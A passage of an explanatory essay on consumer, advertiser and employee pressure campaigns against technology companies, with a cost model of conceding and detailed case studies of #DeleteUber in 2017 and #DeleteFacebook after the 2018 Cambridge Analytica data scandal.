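# What pressure campaigns against large technology platforms achieved, and what carries over to AI developers

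## How outside pressure reaches a large technology company

A pressure campaign is an organised attempt to change a company's conduct by harming its interests rather than by passing a law. Large technology companies have faced many since 2017. Users deleted Uber and then Facebook, advertisers pulled spending from YouTube and later from Facebook, and Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Outside experts attacked Apple's plan to scan photos for child abuse images, and in 2026 users boycotted ChatGPT. The results varied widely, depending partly on what each campaign asked for and how many people joined it.

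In *Private Politics*, the Stanford political economist David Baron (2003) used the title phrase for this kind of conflict, which the parties fight and settle without relying on law-making or the courts. Activists often turn to private politics after trying legislation or the courts without success. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) gives the example of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that could not get the US Senate to raise fuel economy standards and announced that it was going to the customers instead.

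### The five levers

A pressure campaign needs a group whose actions can hurt the company. For a technology company, that group could be users, advertisers, employees, outside experts or regulators.

When users leave a platform, the company loses their fees or the advertising it would have shown them, but departing advertisers take revenue directly. Advertisers usually leave for brand safety, because they don't want their advertisements near content that would embarrass them, and campaigners can use that concern without persuading a single user. Baron and Diermeier describe the same tactic in the timber trade. The Rainforest Action Network wanted Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, but a timber company has little public reputation to damage. The group first went to Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's, which bought the wood or paper and had brands to protect. Lowe's agreed before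 the campaign had run one advertisement against it. Boise Cascade then gave in because it faced losing part of its market.

Employees put pressure on a company by resigning, refusing work and making it harder to recruit their replacements. Baron and Diermeier list student action against a company's hiring among the harms that activists can threaten, along with boycotts and personal criticism of executives. Outside experts can damage a company's technical credibility. Once they have published reasons why a system is unsafe or will not work, the company has a harder time convincing customers, journalists and officials otherwise.

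Regulators can fine a company or bind it with a consent order, a settlement that sets conditions on its conduct and penalties for breach. Baron's definition leaves the law out, but campaigns often end up involving it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) describes the case of Nestlé, which activists boycotted for years over its marketing of infant formula. The company took no credible voluntary action, and governments acted instead. In 2003, India effectively banned Nestlé's promotion of breast-milk substitutes.

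One form of pressure can also lead to another. Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, points out that a firm needs a good image to keep its employees and suppliers and to protect itself from regulation. King (2011) therefore argues in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* that a boycott can cost a firm money without reducing its sales, if enough people read about it.

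### Why leaving a platform is harder than changing petrol stations

In 1995 Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, an outdated oil storage facility, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied it, accompanied by journalists, and German motorists began buying their petrol elsewhere. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) reports that sales at German Shell stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by as much as 40 percent in some areas. Shell dropped the plan in June, less than two months after the occupation began. Conditions strongly favoured the campaign, because the boycotters were paying customers and could take part just by using a different petrol station.

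Few of those conditions hold for a platform such as Facebook or YouTube. Its users mostly do not pay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe a two-sided market, with users on one side and advertisers on the other. One user's departure removes a sliver of advertising revenue, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users will not notice it. (Ride-hailing and subscription services are closer to Shell, since there the user is also the payer.)

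Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time, data or contacts by moving to a rival. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces them to investments that a buyer has made in one seller and would have to make again with the next, such as learning a piece of software or collecting an airline's frequent-flyer miles. A photo archive or ten years of messages is a similar investment.

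Network effects are a separate obstacle. A service has them when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, so a person who leaves alone loses the connection it provided to everyone who stays. Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to switch off TikTok for four weeks, and told them that their answers might lead to a real offer. TikTok users wanted $55 on average if everyone else kept using the app. The average fell to $39 when they heard that the other participants at their university would get the same request and that some would presumably accept. TikTok users were willing to pay $24 on average to have all the participants on campus, themselves included, switch off the app.

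The sample is young and the period short, so the dollar amounts will not transfer to other people. The finding that users ask for less money to leave when others leave too probably does. An appeal to leave one by one therefore has to overcome the $55 price, while a coordinated exit faces a much lower one, though Klemperer warns that users often fail to coordinate or scatter among several rivals. Staying on a platform during a boycott also does not show that a user is content with it, since some users would like the platform gone but do not want to be the only one to leave.

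### The cost of conceding and the cost of refusing

A simple model covers all five levers. The company concedes when it expects to lose less by granting the demand (C) than by refusing and facing continued pressure (R).

Baron and Diermeier give a formal version. The target earns profit $\pi(x_0)$ under its current practices and $\pi(x_D)$ if it meets the demand. The activist offers a reward $r$ for conceding, such as public praise or a promise to leave the company alone, and threatens harm $h$ for refusing. The target concedes only if

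$$\pi(x_D) + r \ge \pi(x_0) - h.$$

Rearranging the condition gives $\pi(x_0) - \pi(x_D) \le h + r$. The left side is C, and the right side is R with the lost reward included as a cost of refusing.

For a technology company it helps to break R into parts:

$$R = (s \times V \times t) + E + P + L$$

Here V is annual revenue, s the share of it that leaves and t the time in years that it stays away. E stands for the cost of resignations and failed hiring, P for damage to reputation, and L for expected legal costs. (Strictly, the first term should count lost profit. On a platform, where one user more or less hardly changes the running costs, the two are close.)

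Suppose a hypothetical platform has revenue of $20 billion a year, and a boycott cuts that revenue by 2 percent for three months, which costs $100 million. Staff losses add $30 million, reputational damage adds $40 million, and a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine adds an expected $10 million. R is then $180 million.

If the boycotters want the company to cancel a contract from which it expects $50 million in profit, it should cancel. Suppose instead that they boycott for the same three months to make it stop using personal data to target advertisements, which would cut revenue by 5 percent. C is then $1 billion a year, and the company should refuse. The boycotters would have to keep their 2 percent away for two years and four months to match even the first year of that loss, with the other costs unchanged.

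The demand about the contract is peripheral, meaning that it affects little revenue and only a small or new line of business or an internal rule. The demand to change advertising is a core one because it would alter how the company earns most of its money. Greenpeace's demand that Shell dispose of one structure differently was also peripheral, but the boycott put Shell's petrol sales across a whole country at risk.

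C and R are forecasts, and the company can get them wrong. The hardest term to forecast is t. Egorov and Harstad treat a boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer losses each day it lasts and each hopes the other will stop first. A company that expects its critics to tire will forecast a low t and wait.

C has hidden parts as well. A company that concedes alone may lose ground to rivals that have not, which is presumably why the head of Citigroup, after giving in to the Rainforest Action Network over the bank's lending, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to do the same. A concession may also invite another demand, from the same group or a different one. Some companies refuse on principle, regardless of the calculation, and Baron and Diermeier account for this by giving every target some probability of being "recalcitrant". Activists prefer targets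 that look likely to yield, so the campaigns that take place are not a random sample.

### How often boycotts win

The best-known systematic evidence comes from *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), a study of boycotts against US corporations that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 firms in the sample, 53 (37 percent) conceded, according to a summary by Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management that NewsOne quotes in *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. King's later article gives a figure of "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts, which is consistent with the 37 percent because it is a minimum drawn from several studies.

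Media attention predicted a boycott's success. This effect was stronger when the company's reputation had recently declined, but an earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference to it. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by damaging reputations, which in the terms used above means that P matters much more than s. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, King later told Northwestern IPR that the typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue, partly because shoppers tend to stick to their habits and partly because boycotters were often never customers.

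Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, studied store visits and card payments for more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 and found that consumer efforts to change companies rarely succeed, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness*. Wang thinks that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* describes one boycott in which the target's supporters bought so much in response that its sales rose.

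The average boycott target in King's 2011 study lost half a percent of its market value after the announcement and 0.7 percent for each further day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). These losses reflect investors' guesses about future harm, not money taken from the company's accounts. Large firms were more exposed to both falling share prices and press coverage, but firms with spare resources resisted the fall in share price better. These findings point in opposite directions for the biggest technology platforms, which are very large and have a great deal of cash.

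King's 37 percent covers only boycotts that a national newspaper reported, and Baron suspects that data on every attempt would show that most failed. It is also unclear whether the rate has held up since 2005. *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (UT News, 2017) counted just 213 boycotts in the six largest US newspapers between 1990 and 2007 and argued that the later surge was overwhelming the public. King has made a similar point and suggested that targets might now do better to wait.

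### Judging what a campaign won

A concession rate also lumps together very unequal prizes. Four grades of outcome are worth separating:

| Outcome | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Statement | Expresses concern or defends itself, and changes nothing |
| Procedural change | Adds a review, an audit or an approval step, and keeps the product or contract |
| Reversal | Drops one product, contract or plan |
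| Standing rule | Binds its future conduct across a whole class of cases |

Only the last three count as concessions, and King's cases illustrate the difference. In 1990, a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows the group thought indecent. The company responded with a statement, buying newspaper advertisements that professed its support for traditional values. In 2001, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had called racist, which was a reversal, and promised to spend more with minority businesses. Boise Cascade's promise to stop logging old-growth forests was a standing rule.

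A promise's duration should be measured separately from its strength, because a strong promise can be short-lived. Ford pledged to raise the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 percent by 2005, but as demand for large SUVs surged, it announced that it would miss the target.

It is hardest to know what the company would have done without the campaign. A company under pressure may announce a change it had already planned, and activists then get credit they did not earn. It is at least as easy to make the opposite error and overlook influence that activists did have. Baron compares private politics to the presidential veto, whose importance can't be judged by counting vetoed bills because Congress alters bills in advance to avoid a veto. Companies likewise change their practices to avoid becoming targets, and no campaign appears in the record. Influence can also arrive late. Kellogg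 Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* describes a 2011 shareholder resolution asking McDonald's to stop using foam cups. The resolution failed, but within two years the company had begun using paper cups in its US stores.

Internal documents are the best evidence of why a company gave way, followed by comparisons with similar companies that faced no campaign. Timing alone is weak evidence, and a company's own explanation is useful but self-interested. Even when a campaign clearly wins, it can be hard to tell which pressure was responsible. In the weeks before Shell gave way over the Brent Spar, motorists were boycotting it, the worker representatives on its German supervisory board had protested, and Germany's economics minister had said his ministry would join the boycott. In the announcement that Egorov and Harstad quote, Shell blamed intense public criticism and hostile politicians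 but did not mention lost petrol sales.

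## DeleteUber in 2017, when users had a close rival to move to

Like Shell's customers in Germany, Uber's riders paid for the service and could often get nearly the same one elsewhere. In January 2017 Twitter users began using the hashtag #DeleteUber to urge riders to drop the app, and many moved to Lyft, Uber's smaller American rival. Five days later Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, gave up his seat on a council advising President Trump. Uber's sales soon recovered, but its share of the American market kept falling.

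### From the travel ban to the resignation

On 14 December 2016, according to Quartz, Kalanick joined the council, a group of business leaders who were to meet the president regularly. Trump signed an executive order on Friday 27 January 2017 that temporarily barred refugees and travellers from seven Muslim-majority countries. The next day border agents detained hundreds of people at American airports, dozens of them at JFK in New York, where a large protest formed.

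The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 19,000 drivers, asked its members not to pick up passengers at JFK between 6 and 7 that evening. The taxi line stayed empty for the hour, as Labor Notes' *New York Taxi Workers Strike Back Against Muslim Ban* describes. Uber kept running, and that night its New York account tweeted that it had turned off surge pricing at the airport, so fares would not rise automatically when riders outnumbered nearby drivers. Many people read the tweet as an offer of cheap rides to break the strike.

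That reading was doubtful. Labor Notes reports that the tweet came just after the strike had formally ended, though before the taxis had returned, while Business Insider reports that Uber switched off surge pricing halfway through the strike. The blog Errata Security (2017) pointed out that higher fares draw extra drivers to a busy place, so switching off surge pricing would have kept drivers away from JFK. KQED noted that Lyft had also kept serving the airport. Uber apologised and denied intending to break a strike, but the hashtag had already spread.

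Dan O'Sullivan, the Twitter user who started the campaign, was protesting more than Uber's tweet. *This Is the Guy Who Started the #DeleteUber Protest* (Farber, 2017) quotes him warning corporations that hoped to "quietly make money" at Trump's side that they would face consequences. Kalanick's council seat fitted that complaint well, and he could still give it up, whereas Uber could do little about a tweet it had already sent.

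On Sunday morning Lyft's founders pledged $1 million over four years to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal group that opposed the travel ban in court. Uber promised a $3 million legal fund for drivers affected by the ban and emailed people who had deleted their accounts to say that it shared their concerns. Kalanick, who had defended his council seat on Saturday, condemned the ban. But calls for a boycott continued, according to PBS NewsHour's *Uber CEO quits Trump business council* (2017). On Thursday 2 February, the day before the council's first meeting, Kalanick told his staff that he had left the council.

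The Los Angeles Times' *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick quits Trump’s advisory council* (2017) reported that Kalanick faced mounting pressure from employees as well as riders, and his memo mentioned the questions and stories employees had brought to him that Tuesday. According to Business Insider's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick has quit Trump's business council*, Uber's technology chief had written an internal email rejecting Trump as his leader, and protesters had blocked the company's headquarters. The resignation was a reversal, in the terms used earlier, and it set no rule about Uber's future dealings with politicians.

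### What the first weeks cost Uber

The best-known figure is the 200,000 deleted accounts that the New York Times reported that week. Fortune calculated that this was 0.5 percent of the 40 million monthly users Kalanick had announced in October, or less if some of the deleted accounts were inactive. But the 40 million users were worldwide and the boycott was mostly American, so Uber lost a larger share of its American riders.

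Uber's ridership fell further than the deletions suggest. The data firm 1010data analysed consumer spending and found 10 percent fewer Uber riders and 30 percent more Lyft riders in the days around Lyft's pledge, according to the Daily Herald's *How #DeleteUber worked in Lyft's favor*. These changes are roughly consistent, since a 30 percent gain for Lyft would account for three-quarters of Uber's loss if Lyft had about a quarter as many riders as Uber. Presumably many people stopped opening the Uber app without deleting their accounts.

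Lyft also passed Uber in US iPhone downloads for the first time that Sunday. It rose from 39th to 4th among free apps between Saturday and Monday, according to Gajanan (2017), in *Lyft Beats Uber in App Store Downloads for the First Time*. On Android phones Uber stayed ahead, at 22nd to Lyft's 65th, according to The Drive. Download charts count new installations, and Uber was already on its regular riders' phones, so the iPhone result is good evidence that people were trying Lyft, but not of how many rides Uber lost. Lyft's lead was gone by the following week, when Uber was back at 12th and Lyft had slipped to 30th, according to Sundararajan and Cianciolo (2017), in *Uber’s Travis Kalanick Will Regret Quitting Donald Trump’s Advisory Council*.

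Lyft's customer base grew 7 percent between 29 January and mid-March, according to later figures from 1010data reported by Kunkle (2017). 1010data also found that 55 percent of the new Lyft riders had used Uber before and that 81 percent of those had stopped using it, according to the International Business Times. Together, these figures imply that about 45 percent of Lyft's new riders had left Uber. However, 1010data had tracked them for only a few weeks, which is too short to show that they had left for good, and other scandals hit Uber during the same weeks.

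MediaPost's *#DeleteUber Deletes Sentiment For Ride-Sharing Service, Lifts Lyft's* reports a Morning Consult poll in which Uber's net favourability (the percentage who like it minus the percentage who don't) fell from 51 to 46, while Lyft's rose from 32 to 33. The article dates the survey to 21–27 January, and the hashtag appeared the day after it ended, so the boycott cannot have caused Uber's drop unless MediaPost printed the wrong dates.

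Two years later, in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Uber (2019) told investors that "hundreds of thousands of consumers" had stopped using the platform within days because of the campaign. Companies tend to overstate risks in a prospectus, since investors may sue over the ones they leave out. But Uber had its own ride data, and it described people who had stopped riding, which is a better measure of lost business than deleted accounts.

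### A smaller share of a growing market

Uber's US sales fell sharply in January and February 2017 but returned to their earlier level by March, according to Bloomberg Second Measure, a firm that tracks consumer transactions. Between March and September, Uber's sales grew 15 percent, while Lyft's grew 33 percent. Uber's market share fell from 83 percent in September 2016 to 73 percent in September 2017.

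Uber could lose share and still do well because far more people were using each service. If Uber's March sales are set at 100, Lyft's were about 26. By September, Uber's had risen to 115 and Lyft's to 35. Uber had added more sales than Lyft, even though Lyft was growing twice as fast. The polling firm CivicScience also found that the number of Uber riders rose steadily through the middle of the year.

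Uber had been losing ground to Lyft for years, so we can estimate how much of the lost share was due to the hashtag by comparing how fast Uber lost share before, during and after the boycott. TXN Solutions, which estimates sales from credit card receipts, provides enough figures for a rough comparison. KQED reports some of them, and Daily Kos' *How Uber CEO Travis Kalanick's stepping down* quotes others from a USA Today article.

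| Period | Uber's US share | Points lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 to start of 2017 | 90% to 83% | 0.4 |
| Start of 2017 to mid-February | 83% to 78.8% | 2.8 |
| Mid-February to early June | 78.8% to 75.3% | 1.0 |
| Early June to end of 2017 | 75.3% to about 74% | 0.2 |

The loss was fastest in the six weeks that included #DeleteUber, and about half of the year's decline came before the harassment scandal broke in February. This is the best evidence that the boycott had a lasting effect, but it is far from conclusive. The 83 percent and 78.8 percent figures come from different news reports, and if TXN changed its method between them, the second row would be wrong.

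Lyft's expansion could also explain its gains. Two days before the hashtag, it opened in 40 new cities, as many as it had added in all of 2016, according to Engadget's *Lyft will reach 100 more US cities by the end of 2017* (2017). It added 50 more in February and had reached 100 by 9 March, The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft expands its market as Uber staggers under controversies* reports. Lyft planned the first launches before #DeleteUber began, and each new city would have raised its national share even without a boycott. Lyft was also already growing fast. It provided 22.8 million rides in February, 137 percent more than a year earlier, according to leaked documents described in The Next Web's *Lyft’s user numbers soared after #DeleteUber* (2017), and a hashtag four weeks old can explain only a little of that increase.

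But expansion does not explain all of Lyft's gains. Many of the new cities were mid-sized places such as Wichita and Baton Rouge, which probably added few rides to the national total in their first weeks. TXN's chief executive told KQED that Lyft made especially large gains in liberal cities such as San Francisco, its home town, where it already operated. The boycott seems to have moved a few points of market share to Lyft sooner than they would otherwise have gone, though some might have gone anyway. Uber's share continued to fall, reaching 67 percent by February 2019, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Donnelly, but Uber attributed the 2018 decline partly to rivals' heavy discounts in its prospectus.

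Academic research on the boycott has mostly looked at questions other than lost rides. *Mens rea, wrongdoing and digital advocacy in social media*, a paper in the Journal of Public Affairs, analyses how boycotters argued their case on Twitter and does not estimate how many rides Uber lost. Work on other boycotts gives some reason to expect a quick recovery. Lasarov, Hoffmann and Orth (2021), in *Vanishing Boycott Impetus*, cite an earlier case in which the boycott ended after eight months and sales returned to their old level. Uber's sales took about two months to recover.

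### Kalanick's departure in June

Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June 2017, nearly five months after the #DeleteUber hashtag appeared. Daily Kos presented this as proof that such boycotts can work, but Uber had a lot of other trouble in those months. In February Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company, and Uber hired a former US attorney general to investigate. Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, sued Uber over trade secrets. A video showed Kalanick swearing at a driver who had complained about falling fares, and in March the New York Times revealed Greyball, software that Uber had used to evade city regulators.

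By the time Kalanick resigned, Uber's sales had been back to normal for months. If lost riders had been the main reason for removing him, February would have been a more natural time. More people had also heard about the harassment claims than about #DeleteUber, by 57 percent to 40 percent in a Morning Consult poll that Fortune (2017) reported in June.

The boycott may still have weakened Kalanick's position. In March three early investors publicly criticised Uber's handling of the harassment claims, which was unusual for Silicon Valley, and the research firm Sustainalytics thought the boycott might be part of the reason. Lyft was raising money that spring, and a larger market share would have helped. Morning Consult asked people who had recently quit Uber what would make them most likely to return, and nearly 30 percent chose Kalanick's removal, while 35 percent chose lower prices. This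 evidence does not show whether he would have kept his job without the boycott. The later scandals are enough to explain his departure from Uber, but his resignation from the council is hard to explain without the boycott.

### Why Uber gave way in five days

The council seat brought Uber no revenue, so C, the cost of conceding, was close to zero in the short run. Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, and Cianciolo saw a larger future cost. Uber planned to use self-driving cars, which threatened driving jobs, and it might later need the goodwill of Trump, whose supporters feared losing those jobs. They thought Kalanick could have stated his opposition and stayed on the council, as Elon Musk did. The future cost was real but distant and uncertain. Uber's riders were also mostly young, urban and liberal, so breaking with Trump was unlikely to provoke a boycott by his supporters.

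R, the cost of refusing, did not have to be large to exceed such a small C. Suppose the 10 percent drop in riders lasted one month and revenue fell in proportion. For every $1 billion that Uber earned in the United States each year, it would lose

$$s \times V \times t = 0.10 \times \$1\text{ billion} \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx \$8\text{ million}.$$

Angry employees and bad press would add to that. Kalanick also had to decide before he knew how long the drop would last. If 3 percent of riders had moved to Lyft permanently, Uber would have lost $30 million a year for every $1 billion of annual revenue. Sales recovered within weeks, but his resignation may have brought some riders back, so the recovery doesn't prove that he could safely have refused to resign.

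Lyft is the reason a permanent loss was plausible. Kiernan, in *5 Reasons Why #DeleteUber ‘Worked’*, calls the two services essentially interchangeable and deletion a one-time act that required almost no change in behaviour. Uber's prospectus likewise lists low switching costs among its risks. Network effects were weak too. A rider needs enough drivers nearby but does not need friends to use the same app, so one person could leave alone and lose very little, unlike the students whom Bursztyn and colleagues asked to give up TikTok. (Lyft was not everywhere. Before its 2017 expansion it covered areas with 177 million people, according to VentureBeat, which is little more than half the country.)

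Switching was easy because joining Lyft took only a few minutes. Second Measure's data suggest that few riders already used both apps. Only 10 percent of ride-hailing customers used both in September 2017, and the proportion had been steady all year. The proportion who used only Lyft rose from about 13 percent in December 2016 to nearly 17 percent in March and 19 percent in September. People who switched probably kept using Lyft out of habit.

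A close rival also has its own reasons to encourage a boycott. If all 200,000 people who deleted Uber had moved to Lyft, Lyft's $1 million pledge would have cost $5 per new customer. Uber was losing money and needed to show investors that its user numbers were growing, so Kiernan argues that it could not risk losing users to keep a formal tie to the administration. ChatGPT's users would also have close rivals to choose from in 2026. *Out of Site* (2019), a paper on software for online boycotts, calls #DeleteUber's success an outlier, and Kiernan also warned activists that the campaign's lessons might not generalise.

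The boycott's limits are easiest to see in Uber's treatment of its drivers, which it left almost unchanged. Some people deleted Uber over that treatment. The company classed drivers as independent contractors, without the protections of employees, and a demand to make them employees would have been a core one. Uber warned in its prospectus that reclassification would force it to "fundamentally change our business model", and it expected to pay between $146 million and $170 million to settle individual drivers' claims while still insisting that they were contractors. Riders who switched to Lyft could punish Uber for its chief executive's politics, but Lyft also classed its drivers as contractors.

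## DeleteFacebook in 2018, when most users stayed

Facebook's users had no comparable service to switch to, as Uber's users had in Lyft. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign, had obtained data on some 50 million Facebook users. The hashtag #DeleteFacebook spread within days. Facebook's number of daily users worldwide still rose in every quarter of that year, and its advertising revenue grew 38 percent to $55 billion, according to Mobile Marketer. The company tightened its rules on data, but the changes did it little harm, and the boycott was only one of several pressures to make them.

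### How a quiz app reached tens of millions of people

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later described what had happened. Commissioner Noah Phillips wrote its account, *Opinion of the Commission*. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and never contested it.

The consultancy had taken an interest in University of Cambridge research which found that the pages a person "liked" on Facebook could predict their personality. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer there, agreed to use the idea commercially. He turned a Facebook app he already had into a personality quiz. In the summer of 2014, a survey firm recruited Americans to take it for a few dollars each. Half of them at first refused to share their Facebook data. The quiz's makers then added a promise not to download names or other identifying information, but the app collected users' Facebook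 IDs anyway. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people gave the app access to their data.

At the time, Facebook allowed an app to collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it, without asking those friends. The company announced in April 2014 that it would end this permission. New apps lost it immediately, but existing apps, including Kogan's, kept it for another year. Kogan used it to collect the birth dates, locations and likes of 50 to 65 million friends, roughly 200 friends for each person who had taken the quiz.

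Kogan used the quiz answers to train an algorithm that estimated personality from likes alone, so it could also score friends who hadn't taken the quiz. His company matched the scores to American voter records and sent them to an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, first for 11 states and then for the other 39. In spring 2015, the company also gave the affiliate some of the underlying Facebook data.

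The first press reports appeared that December. Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and Kogan and the affiliate certified that they had. In March 2018 the New York Times and the Guardian reported the figure of 50 million. AdExchanger reported that critics were especially angry that Facebook had known since 2015 and had not told the people affected. On 4 April, near the end of a long list of changes, Facebook's chief technology officer raised the estimate to as many as 87 million people, most of them in the United States (Schroepfer (2018), *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*).

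### A boycott without a clear demand

Brian Acton, who co-founded WhatsApp and sold it to Facebook in 2014, endorsed the hashtag on 20 March. Three days later Elon Musk took down the Facebook pages of Tesla and SpaceX. Both companies kept their Instagram accounts, though Facebook also owned Instagram.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, stopped advertising on Facebook and, according to Marketing Dive, asked for stronger default privacy settings for outside apps. Most people who used the hashtag made no such demand. Kalanick could give up a council seat, but Facebook could not recover data that had left its servers three years earlier, and it had already closed the permission that Kogan used. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Promises To Restrict Developers’ Data Access On Facebook* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as writing that the company had taken the most important steps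 "years ago".

### What users said and what the figures showed

Between 29 May and 11 June 2018, the Pew Research Center asked American adults who used Facebook what they had done over the past year. Forty-two percent had taken a break of several weeks or more, 26 percent had deleted the app from their phones, and 54 percent had adjusted their privacy settings. About 74 percent had done at least one of these. Among users under 30, 44 percent had deleted the app, according to Rappler.

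These numbers are weak evidence of an exodus. Only about twelve weeks of the year the survey covered came after the March reports, so some of the breaks and deletions must have happened earlier. A person who deletes the app still has an account and can open Facebook in a browser. Pew also asked only Facebook users, which leaves out anyone who had quit for good.

Facebook's results for the same year show no exodus:

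| Quarter of 2018 | Daily users worldwide | Daily users, US and Canada | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.45 billion | 185 million | $11.97 billion |
| Second | 1.47 billion | 185 million | $13.23 billion |
| Third | 1.49 billion | 185 million | $13.73 billion |
| Fourth | 1.52 billion | 186 million | $16.9 billion |

Facebook reported 1.66 billion daily users worldwide in December 2019. It had added 122 million daily users during 2018, according to Zacks, but 115 million of them were outside Europe, the United States and Canada, and the scandal probably mattered less there. The North American figure is therefore the better test of the boycott. It stayed flat for three quarters before rising by 1 million, according to Fortune (2019).

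MarTech's *As Facebook user and revenue growth slows in Q2* reports that Facebook's daily users in Europe fell in the second quarter of 2018. The number stood at 278 million in the third quarter and recovered to 282 million in the fourth. The European Union's new data protection law took effect in May 2018, in the middle of the decline, so the boycott is not the only possible cause.

The Pew survey and the company's figures can both be right. If 42 percent of users each took four weeks off at different times of the year, only about 3 percent would be away on any given day. If people had taken similar breaks in earlier years, the daily count would not change.

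The daily count could also miss a real decline, because it includes anyone who opens Facebook, however briefly. Shortly before the scandal, Facebook (2018) said it had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Revenue in the next quarter was still 49 percent higher than a year earlier, so a boycott that made people use Facebook a little less might not have cost it much.

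The worst financial news came in July, when Facebook reported second-quarter revenue 1 percent below analysts' forecasts and warned that growth would keep slowing. Its shares fell sharply, but investors were reacting mainly to the slowdown, and revenue was still rising by around 40 percent a year.

By the end of 2018, Facebook was earning $34.86 a quarter from each user in the United States and Canada, 30 percent more than a year before, according to Digiday's *Cheatsheet*. The region had 242 million monthly users and brought in about half of Facebook's revenue. At that rate, Facebook could have lost more than a fifth of its users there and still earned as much from the region as a year earlier. A year-long boycott by 1 percent of them would have cost it about $340 million, or 0.6 percent of its advertising revenue.

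### What it cost a user to leave

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through advertisements on the site in autumn 2018 and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was $100. From the 61 percent who had asked for less than $102, the researchers randomly chose some to be paid $102 for deactivating until just after the November elections. They checked participants' profile pages and found that more than 90 percent had complied.

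People who deactivated Facebook for the four-week experiment gained an average of an hour a day, some of which they spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. They became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Nearly all of them went back when the four weeks ended, and only 5 percent still had deactivated accounts nine weeks after the experiment. Several weeks after it ended, they were using the Facebook app about 22 percent less than the control group.

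The sample excludes people who had already quit over Cambridge Analytica and, in the randomised part, those most attached to Facebook. Even so, the $100 figure shows that deleting Facebook was a poor way to put pressure on the company. Facebook earned about $11 from a North American user in four weeks, so the median participant would have given up something they valued at $100 to deny the company $11. An Uber rider who switched to Lyft gave up almost nothing and deprived Uber of the whole fare.

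Much of that $100 presumably depended on other people staying. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) repeated its TikTok experiment with students who used Instagram. Users wanted an average of $47 to stay off Instagram for four weeks, and $37 if other participants at their university had the same offer. They would have paid $6 to have everyone leave, themselves included. When the researchers asked why people kept using apps they wished did not exist, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

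A general dislike of technology companies could produce the same answers, so the researchers also tested map apps. Someone without a map app probably feels less left out. People also valued these apps less when everyone would lose them, but on average they still wanted to keep them. The Instagram result has a weakness because only 46 percent of the people who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of the app.

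Alternatives are also less useful to someone who leaves a platform without their friends. In January 2025, when a US ban on TikTok looked likely, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young American users how much they would value other apps if they alone left TikTok and if everyone had to. Leaving alone did not raise the average value they placed on Snapchat, which people mainly use to message friends, but a ban did, because their friends would also need another app. People also used Facebook in 2018 to keep up with friends, so someone who switched to a rival on their own would have found few of them there.

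The obvious exceptions were apps that those friends already used, and Facebook owned two of the biggest, Instagram and WhatsApp. Someone who left for either one was still a customer of the same company, and Instagram carried its advertising too. eMarketer's *Four Takeaways from Facebook’s Q4 Earnings* notes that Facebook had begun reporting a combined figure for its four main apps, 2.7 billion people a month, which could hide weakness in any one of them. Many people who left the main site probably moved to one of the others, but how many can't be determined from the published figures.

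#DeleteFacebook had no threshold or common date, so each user had to decide without knowing what their friends would do. In the student experiments, by contrast, the mass deactivation was to go ahead only if two-thirds of students at a university joined.

### What Facebook changed

Zuckerberg's admission of a "breach of trust" was only a statement, but Facebook also announced six measures on 21 March and nine more on 4 April, with others to follow. The main ones fall into three of the four grades of outcome:

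| Change announced in March or April 2018 | Grade |
|---|---|
| Audits of suspicious apps that had held large amounts of data before 2014 | Procedural change |
| Notices to people whose data an app had misused | Procedural change |
| Facebook's approval for apps that use data from events, groups or pages | Procedural change |
| End of searching for people by phone number or email address | Reversal |
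| End of Partner Categories, through which data brokers sold ad targeting on Facebook | Reversal |
| Winding down of special data access for partners that built Facebook into their devices | Reversal |
| Apps lose access to a user's data after three months without use | Standing rule |
| Apps may not ask for users' religion, politics, relationship details or reading habits | Standing rule |

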